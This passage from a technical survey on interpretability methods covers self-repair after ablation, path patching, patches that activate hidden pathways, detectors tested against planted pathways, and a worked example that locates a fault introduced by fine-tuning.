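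$$\text{CE} = \sum_{j\ \text{later}} (c'_j - c_j).$$

One more step lies between the residual stream and the logits. A normalization divides the final state by a measure of its size, so the ablation can also change the scale of everything that remains. With $N$ for that change, and with all contributions measured at the intact run's scale,

$$\text{TE} = \text{DE} + \text{CE} + N .$$

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as TE − DE, which includes both CE and $N$.

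In this invented example, an attention head contributes 2.0 logits directly, but removing it lowers the output by only 0.6:

| Part of the logit | Intact | Head removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ablated head | 2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| A later head | 0.1 | 0.7 | +0.6 |
| A later feed-forward step | −1.0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Everything else | 8.9 | 8.9 | 0 |
| Rescaling by normalization | – | 0.3 | +0.3 |
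| Total | 10.0 | 9.4 | −0.6 |

The direct effect is −2.0 and self-repair is 1.4. The later head adds more to the answer's score than it did before, and the feed-forward step, which had been lowering the score, lowers it less. The normalization adds the last 0.3. Removing the head's output made the final state slightly shorter, so dividing by its length enlarges the remaining 9.1 by about 3%.

Someone who only ablated the head would estimate its effect at 0.6 logits. If they only compared the two runs instead, they might notice that the later head's contribution had grown sevenfold and conclude that the later head caused the difference.

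### How much later layers make up for

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, came across self-repair while studying how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found three "name mover" heads that copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence. When they ablated all three at once, the gap between the logits for Mary and John shrank by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The researchers called the eight most influential of these heads "backup name movers".

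They suggested that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, had taught the model to cope with missing parts. McGrath and colleagues found the same kind of compensation in Chinchilla 7B, a language model trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it, though it may have contributed in GPT-2.

McGrath and colleagues ablated each attention and feed-forward layer in turn on 1,209 factual prompts. In the examples they show, one later attention layer increased its contribution while the others hardly changed. Late feed-forward layers that had been lowering the top answer's score also lowered it less. At middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation at these layers was also fairly regular. When they ablated attention layer 23 of 32, a straight line relating direct to compensatory effects explained 92% of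 the variance between prompts.

The pattern differed at both ends of the network. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because they work mainly through later layers. The last layers had only a direct effect, because few layers come after them to respond.

Rushing and Nanda tested single attention heads on ordinary text instead of factual prompts. Many later heads showed self-repair in all the model families they tried, but the amount varied widely from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

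Pythia-1B showed self-repair even for attention heads in its last layer. In that model, attention and feed-forward steps run in parallel, so only the normalization follows the last attention heads. For one last-layer head in the smaller Pythia-160M, resample ablation shrank the final state on 91% of the tokens where the head mattered most, and zero ablation shrank it on all of them.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. They also describe the figure as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. In the invented example, normalization accounts for 15% of the direct effect but 21% of self-repair. For the estimate, they used only the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect, and they limited each token's share to between 0 and 100%. An average of 30% could therefore mean that normalization made up for the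 entire direct effect on 30% of these tokens and none of it on the rest. They treat the figure as evidence that the mechanism matters, not as a precise measurement.

A small total effect is therefore weak evidence that a component does nothing. Ablation can still identify many important components, because later layers usually compensate only partly for a loss and a few components matter far more than the rest. It's less reliable for borderline components, since later layers compensate for the loss of some much more than others.

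### Path patching

To separate a component's direct effect from its effect through others, researchers use path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced. It changes what one component sends to another without changing what it sends elsewhere. For an early head A and a later head B, the steps are:

1. Run the original prompt and save every component's output.
2. Run an alternative prompt, such as the same sentence with different names, and save A's output.
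3. Run the original prompt with A's output from step 2, but hold the other components between A and B at their saved values. Record the input that B would receive.
4. Run the original prompt again with A intact, give B the input from step 3, and recompute everything after B.

If the answer changes, information that travels from A to B matters. To measure A's direct effect, the experimenter treats the output as the receiver and stops at step 3. (Meng and colleagues' frozen feed-forward steps in causal tracing also block selected routes.)

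The result depends on which components stay fixed. Wang and colleagues held other attention heads fixed but recomputed the feed-forward steps, so their "direct" routes include paths through those steps. They used this method to find four heads that influence where the name movers attend. When they patched only the route from those four heads to the name movers, the name movers attended more to John and less to Mary.

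Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend the method to any set of routes by giving each route its own copy of the input. In a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that both add to the residual stream, the output is

$$f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0 .$$

Normally all four copies are equal. Changing only $x_3$ tests whether the second layer uses what the first layer wrote, while the first layer's direct contribution stays the same.

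Path patching can show that a later component compensates, but not whether it was already active before the ablation. Suppose component A contributes 2.0 logits and a single later neuron reads A's output. That neuron could be an "eraser", which subtracts 1.4 logits only when A is present, or a "backup", which adds 1.4 logits only when A is absent.

| Route from A removed | Output with eraser | Output with backup | Change in either case |
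|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 2.0 | – |
| A to output | −1.4 | 0 | −2.0 |
| A to neuron | 2.0 | 3.4 | +1.4 |
| Both | 0 | 1.4 | −0.6 |

Every route has the same effect in both networks. The networks differ in the intact run, where the eraser contributes −1.4 and the backup contributes nothing. In the network with the eraser, A adds only 0.6 on balance in that run, so its total effect correctly describes its net contribution. The total effect greatly understates A's contribution in the network with the backup, where A supplies the whole answer.

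### Whether compensation exists before the ablation

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that compensating components generally resemble the eraser. They studied how four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether a statement is true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly over half of the total effect on the verdict.

Instead of removing these neurons, they moved their activation in steps from its normal value towards its value for a matching statement with the opposite truth value. They call the position on this scale the dose, $\lambda$. It is 1 in the intact model, 0 halfway and −1 after a full swap. At each dose they measured how much a later unit $r$ (such as a neuron) supported the correct verdict, and fitted a straight line:

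$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda .$$

A unit with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ counteracts the main neurons. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B contributed −2.1 in the intact model and +1.1 after a full swap, adding the figures for true and false statements. Linear interpolation gives about −0.5 halfway. If an experimenter removed the signal by setting the main neurons to their midpoint, the later neuron's contribution would rise by about 1.6 but still oppose the verdict.

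Of 81 later units that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth, so the proportion may not hold for other units.

The smooth response is evidence against a backup that switches on only when the signal disappears. It doesn't establish that the response is exactly linear, and a quadratic curve had a much smaller error than the straight line on doses left out of the fit. Ablation doesn't change any weights, so it isn't very surprising that compensation "already exists". It is more informative that many of the units visibly opposed the main neurons in the intact model.

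Ahmad and colleagues then returned to the name-copying task in GPT-2 small and applied doses to two of the three name movers. Seven of the ten later heads they tested responded linearly to the dose, all with negative slopes. The steepest slope, −0.89, was for a head that normally suppresses the name the others copy. The steepest slope among the backup name movers was −0.13.

The earlier paper *Copy Suppression* (2023) also found that suppression explains part of self-repair, with two suppressing heads accounting for 39% of it after ablation of all three name movers. Other components accounted for the rest, and the paper found that backup heads work by a different mechanism, so a single explanation for all self-repair seems premature.

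How far an ablation moves a component may also explain some of the variation between published measurements. Mean ablation moves a component a different distance on each prompt. It pushed one name mover outside the range between the two prompts' normal values in 40% of pairs, compared with 8% for another. Figures such as 70% restoration therefore depend on the ablation method as well as the network.

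Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalization. They swapped activations instead of deleting them, and a swap doesn't necessarily shorten the final state, so their result doesn't contradict the earlier estimate of around 30%. They say their check doesn't carry over to deletion.

*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) compares ablations in a vision model with random disturbances of the same size, and finds that compensation depends on what the missing block had computed as well as on the disturbance's size. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) reports that when researchers erased part of a hidden state, later layers partly rebuilt the erased part. Erasing it in early layers had almost no lasting effect on the output. Erasing it in deeper layers had more effect, because fewer layers remained to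 rebuild it.

### Skipping a layer

Most of these experiments measure how compensation affects an answer's score. In the layer-skipping experiment from the first section, Csordás and colleagues instead measured how much each later layer's update changed in Llama 3.1 70B. They recorded the largest relative change over all tokens in ten mathematics problems, so one strongly affected token could give a high value.

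They also tested whether a layer computes something that *later tokens* use. They chose a position in the text, skipped the layer only up to that position, and measured changes only after it, so any effect had to reach the later tokens through attention.

Skipping a layer in the second half of the network changed later layers' updates relatively little and, except for a few layers near the top, had almost no effect on the processing of future tokens. Yet the late layers were about as important as the early ones for predicting the current token. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mainly refines the current prediction and doesn't produce intermediate results for later use. A researcher who looked only at the effect on later layers might have wrongly concluded that the second half did almost nothing.

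Llama's late layers seem to depend little on each other, while Chinchilla's compensated strongly for ablations well into its second half. The models and tasks differ, and so do the measures. If a layer's update has length 10 and changes by 0.5, the relative change is 5%, but it may still restore most of a lost logit if it points in the direction of the answer. A large relative change could be compensation, further damage, or something that doesn't affect the answer.

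Csordás and colleagues also tested which later layers directly use an earlier layer's output. They removed the earlier layer's contribution from the input of each later layer separately, without passing the resulting changes on, so that changes reaching a layer through the layers in between were left out. The strongest effects on future tokens were confined to a few pairs of layers, which weren't always close together.

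## Interventions that create mismatches of their own

Most of the causal tests so far put the network into an artificial state that ordinary text may never produce. Zero ablation sets an attention head's output to zero, causal tracing adds noise to a subject's embeddings, and single-token patching puts one clean state among corrupted ones. Later layers might respond to such a state in a way they never normally would, in which case a changed answer wouldn't show how the network works when nobody intervenes.

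Combining coordinates from two natural states can produce an unnatural one. Suppose the states for one class of input fill a disc of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). Taking the first coordinate of (1, 0) and the second of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that a convex set of states, meaning one without holes or dents, avoids this problem only if it is a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes.

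They also measured how far three common interventions move the states of language models:

- adding the average difference between two conditions to a hidden state;
- replacing a state with its reconstruction from a sparse autoencoder, a learned dictionary of features like a crosscoder but for a single model;
- distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a rotation of the hidden state so that patching some of the rotated coordinates changes the answer as the researcher's hypothesis predicts.

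Grant and colleagues mainly used the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the smallest average distance the altered states would have to move to match a set of natural ones. As a baseline, they measured the same distance between two sets of natural states. For all three interventions, the distance was larger than this baseline. The researchers note that this doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong, because some unnatural changes do no harm.

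### Harmless and harmful changes

If the next weight matrix is $W$ and a patch adds a vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$, then

$$W(h + v) = Wh ,$$

so the result is the same as without $v$. Such vectors make up the null space of $W$. Grant and colleagues call a change harmful if it activates a "hidden pathway", a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs of the relevant kind but affects the output after the intervention.

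They give an example with four input numbers and three hidden units:

$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5),$$
$$u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).$$

The network answers "class A" if the units add up to more than zero. Each class has two natural states, and the average difference between the classes is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to the class B states should turn them into class A.

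| State | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state, shifted: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state, shifted: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both shifts change the answer to A, but the first does so only through $u_3$, which is zero for every natural state. Its success therefore isn't evidence of how the network normally recognizes class A.

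Grant and colleagues suggest moving a shifted state to the nearest point between the natural class A states. Here that removes the effect, which they take to confirm that the unnatural part of the shift had caused it. However, both shifted states move to (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two natural A states, and the network doesn't classify that point as A either. A point between natural states may not be natural, so this check can also reject an intervention for the wrong reason.

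An unnatural change can also go unnoticed until the context changes. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a third possible answer, C, and a number $c$ supplied by the context. The first shifted state gives A when $c$ is below 0.75 and C when it is above. Natural states give C only when $c$ is above a threshold of 1.25 or higher, depending on the state. An experimenter who tested the shift only at values of $c$ below 0.75 would see the expected answer, A, every time.

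### Training interventions to stay close to natural states

To reduce such changes, Grant and colleagues add a term to the training of DAS. For each patched state $\hat h$, they find natural states that already have the properties the patch should produce, and average them to get a target $h^*$. The added loss is

$$\tfrac12 \|\hat h - h^*\|^2 - \tfrac12 \frac{\hat h \cdot h^*}{\|\hat h\|\,\|h^*\|} ,$$

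which falls as the patched state approaches the target in position and direction. In an existing DAS experiment on a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this term brought patched states closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy.

They also tried a version of the loss that applies only to the coordinates DAS has identified as relevant. On artificial data with ten classes, this loss alone reduced the earth mover's distance to 0.007, from 0.032 with ordinary DAS. Both methods changed the answer as intended more than 99% of the time, but the new loss did better when they trained DAS on one group of classes and tested it on another. Patches with larger distances in training tended to transfer worse, with an $R^2$ of 0.73.

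The loss penalizes harmless and harmful changes alike. Grant and colleagues say that a hidden pathway may still be active even when the distance is smaller.

### A direction that works only when patched

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, cited in the section on factual recall for its work on rank-one edits, describes how patching a single direction can activate a hidden pathway. The direction combines a part that varies with the input but can't affect the output with a part that can affect the output but normally stays constant.

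For example, a small network could map an input $x$ to the hidden state $(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x)$ and output $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. Here $h_1$ varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, $h_2$ could affect the output but is always zero, and $h_3$ carries the input to the output.

Suppose we now patch from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, changing only the first two numbers, which are (5, 0) in the first run and (1, 0) in the second. Patching along the diagonal direction (1, 1) moves (1, 0) along the diagonal until its two numbers sum to 5, as they do in the first run. This gives (3, 2). The second number is no longer zero, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$.

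| What the experimenter patches | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First number | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second number | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second numbers | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Diagonal of the first two | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Third number | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

Replacing the first two numbers completely doesn't change the answer, but replacing only their component along the diagonal changes it as much as replacing the third number does. Someone who tried only the diagonal would conclude that the first two numbers carry the input to the output.

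The paper reports a similar case in GPT-2 small, on the Mary-and-John task from the previous section. The model avoids repeating "John" by using the order in which the names first appear. The experimenters patched between prompts that differed only in that order, so a successful patch should make the model answer "John". They used DAS to find one direction among the neurons of layer 8's feed-forward step and another in the residual stream after layer 8. Earlier work hadn't found that feed-forward step to be part of the mechanism.

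| What they patched | Reduction in the gap between the names' logits | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All feed-forward neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its null-space part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

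Patching all the feed-forward neurons slightly widened the gap, while patching a single direction in their activations nearly halved it. Most of that effect depended on the direction's null-space part, which can't affect the output by itself. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect without its null-space part, and according to the paper, patches there are less prone to the problem.

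Such directions are probably common in feed-forward steps, according to the paper. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each step but only 768 coordinates in its residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on the step's output. Those dimensions can still carry information that varies with the input.

### Whether this is an illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They regard such directions as facts about how networks represent information, and argue that natural activity will usually vary in null-space directions because nothing in training has to prevent it. Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers.

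Wu and colleagues also argue that the null-space test can reject a correct explanation. In the small network, the third number is clearly the right one to patch. But the direction (0, 0, 1) has a null-space part, and when they remove it and patch along what remains, the output rises from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, a loss of 80% of the effect. The misleading diagonal direction loses only 60%, so it does better on this test than the correct one.

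These figures depend on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. If it is rescaled to length 1, the patch for the correct direction gives exactly 5, so that direction looks better, although Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make it look even worse. The same patch for the diagonal also gives 5, because the network has only one output number and any rescaled patch outside the null space replaces it completely. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling.

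The broader point still holds, because a correct direction can overlap with the null space. If removing that overlap weakens the effect, that doesn't prove the patch used a hidden pathway. For GPT-2, the comparison with patching all the neurons is better evidence. If layer 8's feed-forward step normally supplied the order of the names, replacing its whole output should have moved the answer towards "John".

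Wu and colleagues also object that the GPT-2 patch changed only 4.2% of answers, compared with around 85% for DAS in their own work on another model. They interpret this as a failure to find anything. But the patch nearly halved the gap between the logits, which suggests it had a real effect. Several attention heads supply the information about name order, so a patch to one feed-forward step could have such an effect without often changing the answer.

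Both sides accept that the patch can produce activity that natural inputs don't, but they disagree about whether this makes the direction a misleading account of the network or a discovery about what the network can do.

### Testing detectors with planted pathways

In a real model, nobody knows in advance which patches succeed through the model's normal mechanism. Liu and Chen therefore built hidden pathways into four language models (Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B) in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026). The tasks were to choose "is" or "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet", and "he" or "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that".

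Each planted unit responds to activity along one direction, but only above a threshold set higher than any value the benchmark's prompts produce. The pathways therefore do nothing until an intervention pushes activity past the threshold. When a patch succeeded, Liu and Chen switched the pathways off and ran the patch again. If the answer changed back, they labeled the patch as having succeeded by the wrong mechanism.

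In three of the four kinds of pathway, the activations of individual neurons go outside their natural range. The fourth spreads its effect over 128 neurons and keeps each within its natural range, so only the combination of activations is unnatural.

Liu and Chen then compared several ways of detecting wrong-mechanism successes. Some measure how far the patched state is from natural states. Another, from Grant and colleagues, adds the unnatural part of the patch to natural runs and records the largest change in the output. Liu and Chen's own method, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), reruns the patch while holding each later feed-forward neuron within the range it has in natural runs with the same answer. With $Y$ for the gap between the two answers' logits,

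$$\mathrm{HPC} = \frac{\max\bigl(0,\ \operatorname{sign}(Y)\,(Y - Y_{\text{held}})\bigr)}{\text{median } |Y| \text{ in natural runs}} .$$

If a natural gap is typically 4, and holding the neurons in range reduces a patched gap from 5 to 1, HPC is 1.

Each score below is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success above a randomly chosen genuine one, so guessing scores 0.5. Each range covers all four models and both tasks.

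| Detector | Visible in single neurons | Visible only in combination |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to nearest natural state, or to a local plane through natural states | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Mahalanobis distance, which allows for natural spread | 0.28–0.82 | 0.30–0.68 |
| Grant and colleagues' test | 0.57–0.87 | 0.23–0.59 |
| How unnatural later activity is | 0.57–0.94 | 0.35–0.91 |
| HPC | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
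| HPC, also moving later activity close to natural states | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The simplest distance measures often did worse than guessing, because patches that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural states than patches that worked normally. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change is enough to change the answer through a planted pathway, while the normal mechanism often needs a larger one. If so, keeping patched states close to natural ones, as Grant and colleagues' loss does, may not stop patches from working through planted pathways.

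HPC's high scores warrant some caution. One kind of planted pathway is made of new units that are normally silent. Holding neurons in their natural range switches these units off, which is almost the same operation that produced the labels. The scores are also averages over experimental setups. When Liu and Chen pooled the interventions across setups, HPC scored only 0.68 to 0.77 on GPT-2's pronoun task for the pathways visible in single neurons. Rerunning one GPT-2 setup on different hardware changed another detector's score by 0.21.

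The benchmark also showed how easily DAS can find a hidden pathway. On the pronoun task, when Liu and Chen trained DAS with one of the more visible kinds of pathway present, 81 to 100% of its successes depended mostly on the planted units. In GPT-2, adding a training penalty for unnatural activity in later layers cut this to under 5%, while the success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty was far less effective when they prevented DAS from using the main directions in which natural states vary. DAS then succeeded less often, but at least 92% of its remaining successes on this task still used the planted pathways.

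### What carries over to unmodified models

Planted pathways can test a detector, but they don't show how often hidden pathways occur naturally. Liu and Chen therefore looked for patches with an HPC above 1 in the unmodified models. No successes with full-state patches met this criterion, and at most 0.8% of those with average-difference patches or ordinary DAS did in any model and task.

Versions of DAS that were not allowed to use the main natural directions gave mixed results. In Pythia-6.9B, with only the largest component and the ordinary DAS direction excluded, none of 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1. In Qwen2.5-7B, under the same restriction, the HPC was above 1 in 49 of 154 successes on the "is" or "are" task and 10 of 71 on the pronoun task. All of the cases above 1 involved patches at the last token that pushed normally active neurons outside their usual range. These may be real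 cases of a wrong mechanism, but holding neurons in range can also trigger self-repair and distort the estimate.

The low rates elsewhere don't rule out less visible pathways. In the models with planted pathways, the same criterion detected 80 to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when individual neurons left their range, but at most 2.6% when only their combination was unnatural. HPC also covers only feed-forward neurons at the last token, so it could miss a pathway through attention.

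### Which claims the objection affects

A patched state can be unnatural for one network and still occur in another. When a researcher passes a quantized model's hidden state through a full-precision block, the block may receive a state that would never normally occur in the full-precision model. But the quantized model did produce that state, and the inherited error measures how the block changes it. The mismatch matters more if the researcher uses the result to explain how the full-precision model processes its own states.

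A mismatch created by the intervention also matters less for the claim that changing a state *can* change the output. If patching layer 18 turns a wrong answer into a right one, the patch changed the output, whatever route the effect took. Showing that the unpatched network gets its answers by the same route takes further evidence, such as finding that the later neurons involved are also active in natural runs and affect the answer there. Someone who only wants to control the output can accept an unusual route, but should test the intervention in every kind of context where they plan to use it. For example, in Grant and colleagues' extended example, the same shift gives A in one context and C in another.

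## Choosing a test for a local effect

The cases so far used six kinds of test to follow up a mismatch. Each kind checks for something different, so a positive result from one can't replace a result from another.

| Test | What the researcher swaps | What stays fixed | What a positive result supports | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same-input comparison | One layer's version | The layer's input | The layer's own weights add to the mismatch | That the added error changes the output |
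| Whole-state restoration | The full hidden state after a layer | The weights of all later layers | The difference present there changes the output | That this layer produced it |
| Crossing early and late layers | The early part, the late part or both | The text, the cut and the output stage | The late part's effect depends on which early part comes before it | Which layers in either part matter |
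| Holding later modules fixed | One component's output | The outputs of chosen later components | The component affects the output by a route that avoids them | The effect when they can respond |
| Conditional probing | The probe's input, with or without the layer's state | The network and the baseline features | The layer makes a property readable that the baseline didn't | That the network uses the property |
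| Trained repair | The weights of chosen layers | All other weights | Training those layers can reduce the fault | That the fault began there |

Only the first test directly supports an origin claim, and only the last supports a repair claim. Three of the tests in between change a state or swap layers to test the effect on the output. Conditional probing supports a difference claim, but only about what a probe can read.

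### Which tests a case allows

A same-input comparison needs two versions of the layer, such as the original and a quantized or fine-tuned copy. With one model and two inputs, both runs use the same layers, so a researcher can study only how those layers change a difference that began in the input.

Swapping hidden states also requires both runs to use the same coordinates. A quantized copy keeps the original's coordinates, and a fine-tuned model usually does too, though checking for a rotation, as Zhou did, is worthwhile. Separately trained networks need a learned map between their states, and if a patch then fails, the map may be the cause. Probing and repair avoid this problem because they work inside a single network.

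The cases also differ in whether anyone knows the right answer. The experimenters created the causes in the hand-worked network, the adapters and the planted pathways, but nobody knows which layer of GPT-2 XL stores the location of the Space Needle. A researcher with an unexplained fault can partly make up for not knowing its cause by planting a second fault. For example, they could coarsely round the weights of layer 9 in a healthy model and check whether their tests identify layer 9. If the tests identify a different layer, the researcher has little reason to trust them on the real fault.

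### A procedure with an invented example

Suppose a 32-layer model, A, gets further training on legal documents and becomes B. B is better at legal questions, but its accuracy on unit conversions has dropped from 82% to 61%. The hidden states of A and B differ most after layer 18. An engineer collects 500 conversion questions that A answers correctly and B doesn't, and sets other questions aside for later. The numbers are invented.

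The engineer first needs to know how much two healthy checkpoints differ. They train three copies of A on other text for the same length of time, and keep all three because each still converts units as well as A. The table shows relative errors.

| Comparison | Layer 6 | Layer 12 | Layer 17 | Layer 18 | Layer 24 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
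| A and healthy checkpoints, average | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Ratio | 1.0 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.6 |

The healthy checkpoints also differ from A most at layer 18, so that layer seems to enlarge differences in general. B starts to look unusual somewhere between layers 6 and 12.

Next, the engineer runs both versions of layer 18 on A's state, and A's version on B's state. Relative to A's output, the inherited error has size 0.38, the local error 0.08 and the interaction 0.03. These don't add up to 0.40 because the three vectors point in different directions. To get shares that do add up, the engineer can measure how much of each error $e$ lies along the total mismatch $T$:

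$$\text{share}(e) = \frac{\langle e, T\rangle}{\|T\|^2} .$$

Here the shares are 93% inherited, 6% local and 1% interaction. The local error is 0.09 when measured on B's state instead, so the choice of input hardly matters. A's layer 18 would have turned the incoming mismatch of 0.30 into 0.38, which accounts for most of the jump at that layer. Such percentage shares are useful only when the errors don't nearly cancel. At layer 3 of the hand-worked network, the inherited share would be −2,000%.

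The local error might still matter more than its size suggests. To find out, the engineer swaps only layer 18's weights and recomputes everything after it. The score is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of B's wrong answer.

| Other 31 layers | A's layer 18 | B's layer 18 |
|---|---|---|
| From A | +3.0 | +2.7 |
| From B | −0.8 | −1.0 |

B's layer 18 lowers the score by 0.3 in A and by 0.2 in B. The interaction is the difference between these effects, $-0.2 - (-0.3) = +0.1$. The gap between the models is 4.0, so layer 18's own change explains little of it in either model.

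Restoring the whole state would have given a very different impression. If the engineer puts A's state after layer 18 into B, the score rises to +2.6, which recovers 90% of the gap. But A's state from just before layer 18 already raises it to +2.4. *Weight Patching* (2026) draws the same distinction for pairs of related models. It swaps weights to look for the source of a behaviour and uses activation patching to find where the relevant information becomes effective.

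The engineer repeats the same-input comparison for layers 7 to 12 and finds the largest local errors in layers 8 to 11. Replacing those four layers in B with A's versions raises B's score from −1.0 to +1.9. The reverse swap lowers A's score from +3.0 to +0.4. The interaction is −0.3, and these layers clearly matter in both models.

Finally, the engineer tests repairs by retraining different parts of B on conversion problems and measuring accuracy on 1,000 new conversion questions and on legal questions.

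| Retrained layers | New conversion questions | Legal questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 74% |
| 18 | 65% | 74% |
| 26, chosen at random | 64% | 74% |
| 8–11 | 75% | 72% |
| 22–25, chosen at random | 68% | 73% |

Retraining layer 18 helps a little, but so does retraining layer 26. With 1,000 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the difference between the two could easily be due to chance. The random group of four layers is a control, because training four layers may help more than training one, wherever they are.

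A careful report of all this might read:

> On 500 conversion questions that A answered correctly and B did not, the models' hidden states differed most after layer 18, but 93% of the difference was inherited from earlier layers. Swapping layer 18 alone between the models changed the logit gap by 0.2 to 0.3 out of 4.0, with an interaction of 0.1. Retraining layer 18 helped about as much as retraining a randomly chosen layer.

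The repair test needs new questions because a rule for choosing layers can fit old results and still fail. Labiosa and colleagues had two measures that correlated with adapter success across the layers of three models, with absolute correlations between 0.54 and 0.75, but when they used the same measures to choose a window in Qwen, a fourth model, they got the worst one.

A repair can also damage something else, like B's knowledge of law. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that correct a model by altering its hidden states as it runs, therefore tests each method on 50 failures the model actually produced, generated prompts close to those failures, and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. It tunes the methods' settings on separate data and keeps them unchanged for the final evaluation.

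### Controls for patching

Patching code can go wrong without raising an error, for example by changing the wrong layer. The simplest check is a same-state patch, which puts a run's own hidden state back into it. The output should stay exactly the same, and if it changes, the code is altering something it shouldn't.

A same-state patch can't detect every mistake. It would pass even if the patch did nothing, or if the tokens of two different prompts didn't line up. It can also miss a problem with stored values. Language models usually save some of attention's intermediate results to avoid recomputing them, and a hybrid of two models could read results saved by the wrong one. Zhou switched this storage off, so the late layers computed everything from the patched states.

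Patching all layers at once exposes most of these mistakes. If that doesn't restore nearly every answer, the patch has left something out, and a low recovery at one layer is weak evidence about that layer.

Random patches catch the opposite error, in which almost any disturbance changes the answer. The patch can be noise or a state from an unrelated prompt, and the state is more like what the network normally receives. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends patching unrelated states and repeating the experiment on new families of prompts. The random patch should be as large a disturbance as the real one. In one of Zhou's controls, shuffling a vector's coordinates and flipping their signs, which preserves its size, produced only 0.31 times the normal effect. So size alone didn't explain the result, though it may have contributed.

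Patching in both directions guards against the false negatives that dependent and backup components can cause. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, offers both directions and reserves zero ablation for cases with no pair of contrasting inputs.

The way researchers damage the input also affects the result. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the noise used in causal tracing with swapping the subject for a similar one of the same length, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". In GPT-2 XL, restoring feed-forward outputs at the last subject token gave a clear peak around layer 16 with noise. With swapped subjects, the peak was two to five times lower and hardly stood out.

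Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal mechanisms as well as removing information. On the Mary-and-John task, the name movers in GPT-2 small normally give 0.58 of their attention to "Mary". After noise, they split it between the names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the heads that direct the name movers recovered the full logit gap when the name had been replaced, but only 49% of it when noise had been added. Zhang and Nanda don't conclude that results from noise are false. On some arithmetic tasks, replacement gave the sharper peak. They recommend replacement wherever a suitable word exists.

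The results also depend on which words the experimenter replaces. Experiments that changed the second "John" missed most of the name movers, while those that changed the first "John" and "Mary" found all three with almost every method. Patching can only trace what differs between the two prompts. In an example from Heimersheim and Nanda, one prompt asks for the Colosseum's city and the other for its country. Patching between them would find the parts of the model that decide which fact to recall, but not the parts that identify the building.

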